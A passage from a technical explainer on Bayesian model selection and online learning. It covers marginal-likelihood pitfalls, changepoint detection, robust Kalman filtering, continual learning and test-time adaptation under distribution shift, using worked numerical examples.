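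Some of these failures may come from the Laplace approximation rather than the marginal likelihood. For example, suppose the data depend on a parameter w only through sin(w), and the prior is uniform from −α to α. The posterior has equally high peaks every 2π. Doubling α halves the prior density at each peak but doubles the number of peaks, so the true marginal likelihood stays about the same. The Laplace approximation includes only one peak, so its estimate halves. A network's posterior also has many peaks, so the approximation can penalise wide priors too heavily.

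The estimate depends on the curvature at a single point, and dropping most of the curvature matrix adds more error. But the three-frequency and nine-frequency models had exact marginal likelihoods, so a better approximation wouldn't prevent every failure.

### Leaving out the early predictions

Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the first terms of the chain rule. The conditional marginal likelihood,

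log p(Dₘ, …, Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₘ₋₁, M),

updates the model on the first m − 1 observations and scores only its predictions of the rest. In the example with two priors, suppose the first 50 observations also average 0.5. The last 50 then favour the narrow prior by only 1.004 to 1, which is a much better description of the difference between the trained models.

The conditional marginal likelihood also favoured the nine-frequency model, and it correlated positively with the networks' test accuracy at both high and low prior precision. It ranked the largest convolutional networks too low because they were accurate but overconfident. Temperature scaling improved the ranking, as it did in the earlier comparison of the 60% and 80% models.

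Andreas Kirsch, in the ICLR Blogposts article, replied that the conditional marginal likelihood is close to ordinary cross-validation. The two are the same if only the last observation is scored and every observation takes a turn as the last. With more held-out observations they differ, because the conditional version keeps updating the model as it scores them. Lotfi and colleagues give an example with two equally weighted networks and two observations. One network gives the observations probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1. An average with fixed weights gives each observation a probability of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. If the weights are updated after the first observation, the average moves towards the network that predicted it well, which predicts the second badly. The second observation then gets only 0.18, and the product is 0.09. Validation loss keeps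 the weights fixed, which is appropriate for a model that will stay fixed in use.

Kirsch also found that the code for the original network experiment had calculated the validation loss of the Bayesian average by mistake. Lotfi and colleagues corrected the error and reported that the conclusion was the same. They said the error affected one panel of one figure and that most of their experiments used exact calculations. They now say the two measures correlate similarly with test accuracy, while Kirsch reads the plots as favouring validation loss. In his comparison, many of the corrected values for convolutional networks were almost equal to the validation loss of a single network, which suggests that the Laplace approximation captured little of the updating.

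Choosing by the conditional marginal likelihood can also give poor results. Kirsch compared three linear regression models with 64 inputs that differed in prior width and assumptions about the noise. All three models were wrong to some degree. The full marginal likelihood wasn't highest for the model that predicted best. The conditional version, with half the data used for updating, was highest for that model only once about 400 of the 500 training examples were available.

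Lotfi and colleagues say they never meant their method to replace cross-validation. Its main practical advantage is that gradients can tune thousands of hyperparameters at once, which ordinary cross-validation can't do. For choosing among a few trained networks, validation loss is simpler and seems to work at least as well.

### Certainty when every candidate is wrong

Multiplying each model's marginal likelihood by its prior probability and rescaling gives the models' posterior probabilities. These add up to 1 even if every model is poor, so a model can get a probability of 0.999 just because the others are worse. In the earlier example of rain on 75% of days, one wrong model was slightly better than the other, and the posterior concentrated on it. If two wrong models are equally good, chance determines which one gets the higher probability.

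Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two models start with equal probabilities. One always gives rain a probability of 0.62, and the other gives it 0.38. They have the same expected log loss, but each wet day moves the log odds about 0.5 nats towards the first model, and each dry day moves them as far towards the second. After 10,000 days, the log odds have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.5 × √10,000, or 50 nats. A deviation of that size corresponds to odds of 5 × 10²¹ to 1. In about 95% of such records, one of the models ends up with a probability above 95%. More data make this false certainty worse, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days.

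The average difference in log loss is much more stable. After 10,000 days its standard error is 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005 nats, so a statistician would correctly report that the models are nearly equal.

In *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026) build a selection method on this idea. They tabulate each model's log loss on each observation, with a row for each observation and a column for each model. They then fit a multivariate normal distribution to the rows and calculate a posterior for the models' expected losses. The method doesn't assume that any candidate is correct.

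Analysing the columns together matters because models often have high losses on the same cases. If two models' losses each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, then with 10,000 observations each average has a standard error of 0.01, but the difference between the averages has a standard error of only 0.0014.

The user also sets a tolerance δ, and the method looks for the simplest model whose expected loss is within δ of the best. To make δ easier to interpret, Choi and colleagues compare it with the gap in loss between the best model and a deliberately uninformative one. If those two models have losses of 0.40 and 0.69 nats, a model within a tolerance of 0.01 gives up at most about 3% of the possible improvement.

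Among models of equal complexity, the score falls gradually with distance from the best model. With 10,000 observations, a model 0.005 nats behind the best gets a factor of about 0.73, so tied models can both keep high scores. Choi and colleagues prove that the method remains stable when models are tied.

They illustrate the problem with the speeds of 4,215 galaxies, which they model as a mixture of normal distributions. As the sample grew from 40 galaxies to 4,000, the Bayesian posterior moved towards mixtures with more components. This is typical when no mixture is exactly right, because smaller imperfections become detectable in a larger sample. With the tolerance, a user can stop adding components when the improvement is too small to matter.

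### When the data to be predicted come from elsewhere

The marginal likelihood scores a model only on source data, so it can distinguish two hypotheses only if they assign different probabilities to those data. For instance, it can't distinguish "green" from "grue", or choose a prior for the weights on pixels that were always black in the source data.

Preferring constrained models can help under shift if the constraint also holds on the target. If y is a multiple of x on both source and target, a straight line will extrapolate well, while a polynomial with 100 terms may make large errors outside the source's range. The marginal likelihood would be higher for the line, but source data alone can't show that the relation continues beyond their range.

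Immer and colleagues suggest that marginal likelihood could help in nonstationary settings, where validation data may be unavailable. It lets engineers tune a model without setting aside labelled cases, but it doesn't provide the missing information about the target distribution.

Lotfi and colleagues tested their conditional version of the marginal likelihood on two transfer tasks. A neural network extracted features, and a Gaussian process made predictions from them using a kernel, which measures similarity between inputs. They tuned this system on one set of data, using either the standard or the conditional marginal likelihood, and tested it on another. One task was to estimate head angle in photographs of people who were not in the training set. The other was to classify EMNIST characters after training on Omniglot, a different collection of handwriting.

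| Test | Kernel | Marginal likelihood | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head angle, squared error | RBF | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.066 ± 0.08 |
| Head angle, squared error | Spectral | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.076 ± 0.05 |
| EMNIST, accuracy in % | Cosine | 73.06 ± 2.36 | 75.34 ± 0.35 |
| EMNIST, accuracy in % | Cosine with batch normalisation | 75.06 ± 1.10 | 76.03 ± 0.57 |
| EMNIST, accuracy in % | Linear | 75.97 ± 0.70 | 75.64 ± 0.38 |

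The conditional version did better in four of the five comparisons, which Lotfi and colleagues call a clear improvement. But if the ± values are standard errors, as their figure labels them, every difference is smaller than its combined standard error, so the table is weak evidence that the conditional version helps under shift.

With labelled target cases, the same formula can measure what the user needs. Let D_S be the source data and D_T the target cases. The score

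log p(D_T | D_S, M)

updates the model on the source and tests it on the target. If the model then stays fixed, this is its total log-likelihood on the target cases, so the criterion has become an ordinary target validation score.

Suppose we score the two trained models, one for each prior on the mean, on ten target observations that average 3. The source data favoured the narrow prior by 88 to 1, but the target score favours the wide one by 1.15 to 1. Both models predict a value near 0.5 and are about equally wrong, which the target score shows and the source evidence doesn't. Adding the source and target scores would obscure this, because the total still favours the narrow prior by about 77 to 1.

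Choi and colleagues' method can also use a table of target losses. Using 10,000 source cases, the method might estimate the difference between two models to within 0.005 nats, but that margin covers only sampling error on the source. If the difference between two fixed networks' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across cases, 200 labelled target cases give a standard error of 0.035 nats, which is enough to detect a difference of 0.1 nats on the target most of the time.

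## Updating a model while the data are shifting

A hospital can use labelled target cases to find the best of several fixed models, but its patients and equipment may keep changing afterwards, so it may want to update the model as new cases arrive. It can do this with Bayes' rule, using the posterior after each case as the prior for the next. But the updates can be far too slow if the likelihood is defined for a distribution that never changes.

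### How old data outweigh new data

Suppose we start with a uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads and then see 500 heads in 1,000 flips. The coin then changes, and 90 of the next 100 flips are heads. The posterior mean rises only from 0.50 to 0.54. The posterior's standard deviation is 0.015, so it puts almost no probability on values near 0.90. If the coin keeps giving 90% heads, the posterior mean reaches 0.80 about 3,000 flips after the change.

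Model choice has the same inertia. If one model was better by 0.01 nats per case over 100,000 old cases, it leads by 1,000 nats. A rival that is better by 0.5 nats per new case needs 2,000 new cases to catch up. Ten new cases would have favoured the rival by 148 to 1 if the two had started level.

In both examples, the fault lies in the assumed likelihood, not in Bayes' rule. The likelihood treats every observation as evidence about one constant relation. Such a model is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the data doesn't matter (ICLR Blogposts). The coin model would have reached the same posterior if the 590 heads had been spread evenly over the 1,100 flips.

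A model that allows for change takes account of the order of the flips. Suppose it includes a 1 in 1,000 probability, at each flip, that the coin's chance of heads changes to a new, unknown value. After all 1,100 flips, the posterior odds favour a single change after flip 1,000 over no change by about 40 billion to 1, and the estimated chance of heads after the change is 0.89. If 27 of the first 30 flips after flip 1,000 are heads, the odds at that point are already about 6 to 1.

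### Forgetting old observations

The simplest fix is exponential forgetting, which multiplies the weight of all earlier observations by a constant below 1 before each update. With a constant of 0.95, an observation keeps 36% of its weight after 20 steps and 0.6% after 100. Like tempering, this method raises each observation's likelihood to a power, but it uses smaller powers for older observations.

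The table shows the average estimate of the chance of heads after the coin changes from 50% to 90%.

| Method | After 20 new flips | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance of heads | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Forgetting at 0.95 per flip | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fresh start at the change | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Forgetting makes estimates noisier. With a forgetting factor of 0.95 per flip, the effective sample size never exceeds 39, however many flips are recorded. While the coin is still fair, the estimate is typically off by 0.08, compared with 0.016 for an estimate from all 1,000 flips. This error adds about 0.013 nats per flip to the loss. After 100 flips of the changed coin, the fixed model's error adds 0.31 nats per flip, so forgetting is worthwhile if changes of this size are common enough.

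Forgetting also limits the lead a model can build up. With a forgetting constant of 0.999, a model better by 0.01 nats per case never gets more than 10 nats ahead. The other model then needs about 20 new cases to catch up instead of 2,000.

We can choose the constant by comparing how well the model would have predicted each observation under different values, before being updated on that observation. But a value that worked well last year may work poorly next year if the data start to shift faster or slower.

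### Detecting abrupt changes

Changepoint detection tries to find the moment when the data changed and discards what came before. The most popular Bayesian version, which two pairs of researchers developed independently in 2007, tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change. For each new observation, it does the following:

1. For every possible run length, it predicts the observation from the data since the supposed change.
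2. It multiplies each run length's probability by the probability it gave to the observation, and by the chance that no change has just happened.
3. It gives the remaining probability to a new run, whose prediction comes from the original prior.
4. It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and averages the predictions for the next observation using these weights.

The number of possible run lengths grows by one with each observation, so programs usually keep only the most probable ones.

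### Following gradual drift

A state-space model assumes that the parameters change a little at every step. The Kalman filter is the standard method for updating such a model when everything is linear and normally distributed. Suppose a quantity drifts by a random amount with variance Q at each step, and an instrument measures it with noise of variance R. The filter keeps an estimate m with variance P. For each reading y, it adds Q to P, because the quantity may have moved, and then updates the estimate:

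K = P / (P + R), new estimate = m + K(y − m), new variance = (1 − K)P.

The gain K is the share of the prediction error that the filter corrects. If Q is zero and the prior is very wide, K is 1/n at the nth reading, so the thousandth reading corrects only a thousandth of the error. If Q is a hundredth of R, the gain settles at about 0.095, and the filter takes 23 readings to remove nine tenths of the error after a sudden jump.

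*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) observes that most existing methods assume either abrupt changes or gradual drift. In *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024) found that the wrong assumption can make predictions worse. They predicted electricity demand an hour ahead, updating a small neural network on nearly 32,000 observations from March 2017 to November 2020.

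Demand shifted around 7 March 2020, a change attributed to Covid lockdown rules. Before then, a changepoint detector that tracked only one run length reset about twice a day, apparently in response to the daily cycle. Afterwards it stopped resetting and adapted slowly, while a filter that assumed gradual drift adapted much faster.

The researchers also tested a new method that handles both kinds of change. It calculates the probability that the current run is continuing. If this probability falls below a threshold, the method returns to the original prior. Otherwise it moves the estimate partway back towards the prior, and further when the probability is lower. This method had the lowest error over the whole electricity record.

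The new method wasn't always the best choice. In a simulation with slow drift and occasional jumps, the detector did worst when it tracked only one run length, but it outperformed the new method when it could track enough run lengths. In another simulation, the new method gave the most accurate predictions but found far fewer changepoints than there were. Someone who wants to know when a process changed may therefore need a different method from someone who only wants good forecasts.

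### An outlier or the start of a shift

A method that adapts quickly also reacts strongly to errors in the data. In the earlier instrument example, a misplaced decimal point turned a reading of about 10 into 100. A Kalman filter with a gain of 0.095 would move its estimate to 18.6.

A reading of 100 could be an error, or it could be correct and the first sign of a lasting change. Its likelihood under the current model is tiny in either case, so we can't use that likelihood alone to decide whether to ignore the reading or update the model. We also need to know how often errors and shifts happen, and what readings each would produce.

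Suppose one reading in 100 is an error and one in 1,000 starts a lasting shift, and that both are equally likely to produce a value near 100. After a single such reading, the odds favour an error by 10 to 1. If the next reading is also near 100, the odds favour a shift by at least 10 to 1, because a lasting shift makes a second such reading likely, while the alternative requires a second independent error. Another reading often shows whether the data have shifted, but the hospital may have to treat a patient before that reading arrives.

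Standard changepoint detection readily infers a shift. It compares a reading's density under the current run with its density under the original prior, which is usually wide enough to accommodate any new level. Suppose the prior for the level has a standard deviation of 100, and the chance of a change at each step is 1 in 1,000. A single reading of 16, six noise standard deviations above the current level, favours a change by about 650 to 1. The model doesn't allow for recording errors, so it can only explain a reading that far out as a change.

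Another method that Duran-Martin and colleagues describe chooses the amount of forgetting that makes the newest observation most probable. Forgetting more widens the forecast, which makes an observation far from the predicted value more probable. The method therefore tends to forget more after such an observation, even if the process generating the data has not changed.

One possible remedy is a likelihood with heavier tails, such as a Student-t distribution. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) takes this approach because, with a normal likelihood, an extreme outlier can produce two false changepoints, one just before it and one just after it. But Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, argue that heavier tails do little for online detection, because they raise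 the outlier's density under the current run but can also raise it under the prior, and the detector depends on the ratio of the two.

How much heavier tails help depends on the prior and the size of the outlier. In the instrument example, the prior is so wide that heavier tails hardly alter the predictive density for a reading after a change. With a Student-t likelihood with four degrees of freedom, the reading of 16 favours no change by about 300 to 1, but the reading of 100 still favours a change by about 1,300 to 1. Heavier tails work better in hindsight, once the next reading has returned to 10. Explaining the 100 by a change would then require a second change back, and the odds favour no change by about 70 to 1.

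### Robust changepoint detection

Knoblauch and colleagues instead limit how much any one observation can affect the odds by replacing each log density in the run-length calculation with the bounded density power score described earlier. With α = 0.15, the reading of 100 leaves the odds at 45 to 1 against a change. If the next reading is also 100, the odds become about 6 to 1 in favour, because the new run predicts that reading well. This lets the detector ignore an isolated error, but it reacts to a real shift one reading late.

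A general version of the result holds for Bayesian linear regression. With suitable settings, a single observation, however extreme, can never make a changepoint the more probable explanation. The proof requires that the forecast variance doesn't become too small.

Knoblauch and colleagues tested the robust method on well-log data, a standard series of measurements from a drilled well, and left in the outliers that researchers usually remove before testing a detector. The standard detector's most probable run length fell to zero 145 times, and over 90% of the changes declared on that basis were false. Even when the researchers looked for the most probable set of changepoints overall, the standard method wrongly flagged eight outliers as changes. The robust method flagged none and reduced the squared prediction error by 10%.

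In air-pollution data from 29 London stations, the robust detector found one changepoint, which matched the introduction of the congestion charge in February 2003. The standard detector again had a false discovery rate above 90%, though that figure depends on the researchers' judgement because nobody has a complete list of the real changes in London's air. The robust detector's average predictive likelihood was 10% higher, which is useful separate evidence in its favour.

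The method was slow, taking up to half a second per observation on the well-log data. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) made robust detection more than ten times faster by replacing the density power score with one based on the slope of the log density, which allows exact updates by simple algebra.

During the brief "Twitter flash crash" of April 2013, the standard detector declared three changepoints in the Dow Jones share index, while the paper's detector declared none. The paper counts the three as errors, which is right for someone interested in lasting changes. A trader who wanted a warning of the crash might have preferred the standard detector.

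### Robust filtering

Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, apply a similar idea to the Kalman filter. They multiply each observation's log-likelihood by a weight that falls as the prediction error e grows:

w² = 1 / (1 + e²/c²).

The constant c sets how much error the filter tolerates. With c = 4 and R = 1, an error of 1 gets a weight of 0.94, and the reading of 100 gets 0.002. That reading moves the estimate by 0.02, compared with 8.6 in the ordinary filter. A proof shows that an observation's influence on the posterior is bounded in this filter and unbounded in the ordinary one.

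In a simulation of a moving object whose measured position was sometimes badly wrong, the new filter tracked the object well and ran as fast as the ordinary Kalman filter, while two earlier robust filters took up to 3.7 and 5.3 times as long. A second test trained small neural networks one case at a time on tabular data with 10% of the outputs replaced by random values. Two versions of the new filter were the only methods with both a lower median error and a shorter running time than online gradient descent. The settings in both tests were tuned on the first trial, which in the tracking task requires knowing the object's true position.

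A filter that ignores large errors is also slow to follow a large jump. If the instrument's true level rises from 10 to 100 and stays there, the robust filter with the settings above takes well over 200 readings to remove 90% of the error, while the ordinary filter takes 23. The researchers list a related limitation, that their method isn't robust to outliers in the process being measured.

Combining the robust filter with a changepoint detector can address this problem. In the study that covered electricity demand, Duran-Martin and colleagues simulated a relation that changed abruptly about once every 100 steps, with heavy-tailed noise. Ordinary Bayesian updating did well until the first change and much worse afterwards. The standard changepoint detector flagged outliers as changes, so it kept discarding what it had learned. The combined method had the lowest error over 30 runs. Its error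 rose after each real change but soon fell again.

### Updating a network without losing old skills

The methods described so far are designed to predict the next observation, so forgetting old data does no harm if the old conditions never return. But a hospital that replaces one of its two scanners still needs a network that can read images from both the new scanner and the one it kept. The goal of continual learning is to learn from new data while still performing well on old data.

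A network can lose an old skill even when one set of weights would fit both the old and the new data. Suppose a model predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. All the old cases have x = (1, 0) and y = 1, and training has found the weights (1, 0). All the new cases have x = (1, 1) and y = 3. The weights (1, 2) would fit both sets, but gradient descent on the new cases changes both weights equally and arrives at (2, 1). The model now predicts 2 for the old cases instead of 1. Maximizing the likelihood of the new data doesn't prevent this, because (1, 2) and (2, 1) fit those data equally well.

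*On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) examines sequential Bayesian updating, which uses the old posterior as the prior for the new data. In this example, the old cases determine w₁ precisely but contain no information about w₂. If the posterior variances of w₁ and w₂ are 0.01 and 1, the update gives (1.02, 1.98), which is nearly right for both sets of cases. An approximation that gave both weights the same variance would produce (2, 1), as gradient descent does.

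The exact posterior would therefore preserve the old skill, but for a neural network it is much too complicated to store. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) cites a 2020 paper titled "Optimal continual learning has perfect memory and is NP-hard". NP-hard problems have no known method that is fast in every case.

Exact updating would also adapt slowly, as in the coin example, if the relation between images and diagnoses had changed. Images from the old and new scanners look different, so a network can learn a separate response to each. But if the same image now calls for a different diagnosis, no fixed network can be right about both the old and the new cases. Ordinary gradient descent usually favours recent data, because its result depends on the order of the examples. This helps when the relation has changed but hurts when the old skills are still needed.

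Old conditions may also return, as when a lockdown ends. Some of the methods that Duran-Martin and colleagues review therefore estimate which past observations belong to the current conditions, instead of keeping only the most recent ones. The number of possible selections doubles with each observation, so in practice these methods can consider only a few.

Fine-tuning a language model by likelihood carries the same risk, because the loss on the new text doesn't measure what happens to other skills. For instance, Wu and colleagues' small maths model did worse on olympiad problems after ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions than before it.

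A common precaution is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training data. Suppose a model must give the same forecast for the fair coin and the 90% coin. Trained only on the 90% coin, it forecasts 0.90 and has a log loss of 1.20 on the fair coin. If fair-coin flips make up 20% of the training data, it forecasts 0.82. Its loss on the fair coin falls to 0.96, while its loss on the 90% coin rises only from 0.325 to 0.350. The right share of old examples depends on how often the model must forecast each coin.

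### Adapting without labels

New inputs often arrive long before their correct labels. Test-time adaptation updates a network on these unlabelled inputs. Tent (2021) does this by minimising the entropy of the network's predictions, which makes them more confident.

The entropy of a prediction is the log loss the network would expect if its own probabilities were right. For two classes with a logit gap z and a probability p for the first class, a step that reduces entropy changes z in proportion to

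z · p(1 − p).

The update has the same sign as z, so it strengthens whichever answer the network already prefers. It strengthens a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.80 exactly as much as a right one at the same confidence. The update is largest at a confidence of about 0.82 and close to zero when the network is nearly certain or completely undecided.

Even so, the method can correct some shifts. Suppose a network originally gave healthy patients a logit gap of +2 and sick patients a gap of −2, and the two groups are equally common. A new scanner adds 1 to every gap, making them +3 and −1. If adaptation can only add the same constant to every gap, the less confident group has more influence, and the constant moves towards −1. Adding −1 restores the original gaps and a confidence of 0.88 for both groups.

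If the scanner instead adds 1.8, the gaps become +3.8 and −0.2. The network still classifies everyone correctly, but the healthy patients now have more influence on the update. Adaptation pushes the gaps up until the network calls every patient healthy, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The entropy keeps falling towards zero, because a network that always gives the same answer with certainty has the lowest possible entropy, so someone who monitored only the entropy would think the network was steadily improving.

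Adaptation can also reduce entropy without changing any answers, by scaling up all the network's logits. With two classes, doubling the logits raises a confidence of 0.80 to 0.94. If 0.80 was the right confidence, the adaptation has made the network overconfident and undone the benefit of temperature scaling.

A language model can instead adapt by minimising its perplexity on the incoming text. This objective is safer in one respect, because the targets are words that someone wrote rather than the model's own guesses, so a model that predicted the same word everywhere would have a very high loss. But lowering perplexity on patients' notes improves the model of the notes, p(x), without necessarily improving the diagnosis, p(y|x). If the new hospital's doctors use a familiar abbreviation for a different disease, the notes alone may not reveal the change. Sagawa and Kojima's chemical models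 showed the same gap between p(x) and p(y|x).

A hospital that adapts a network without labels can keep the original and check both against occasional confirmed diagnoses. It doesn't need many to notice if the adapted network has collapsed into giving every patient the same diagnosis. If there are two equally common diagnoses, a network with 90% accuracy gets about 18 of 20 patients right, while a collapsed one gets about 10 right.
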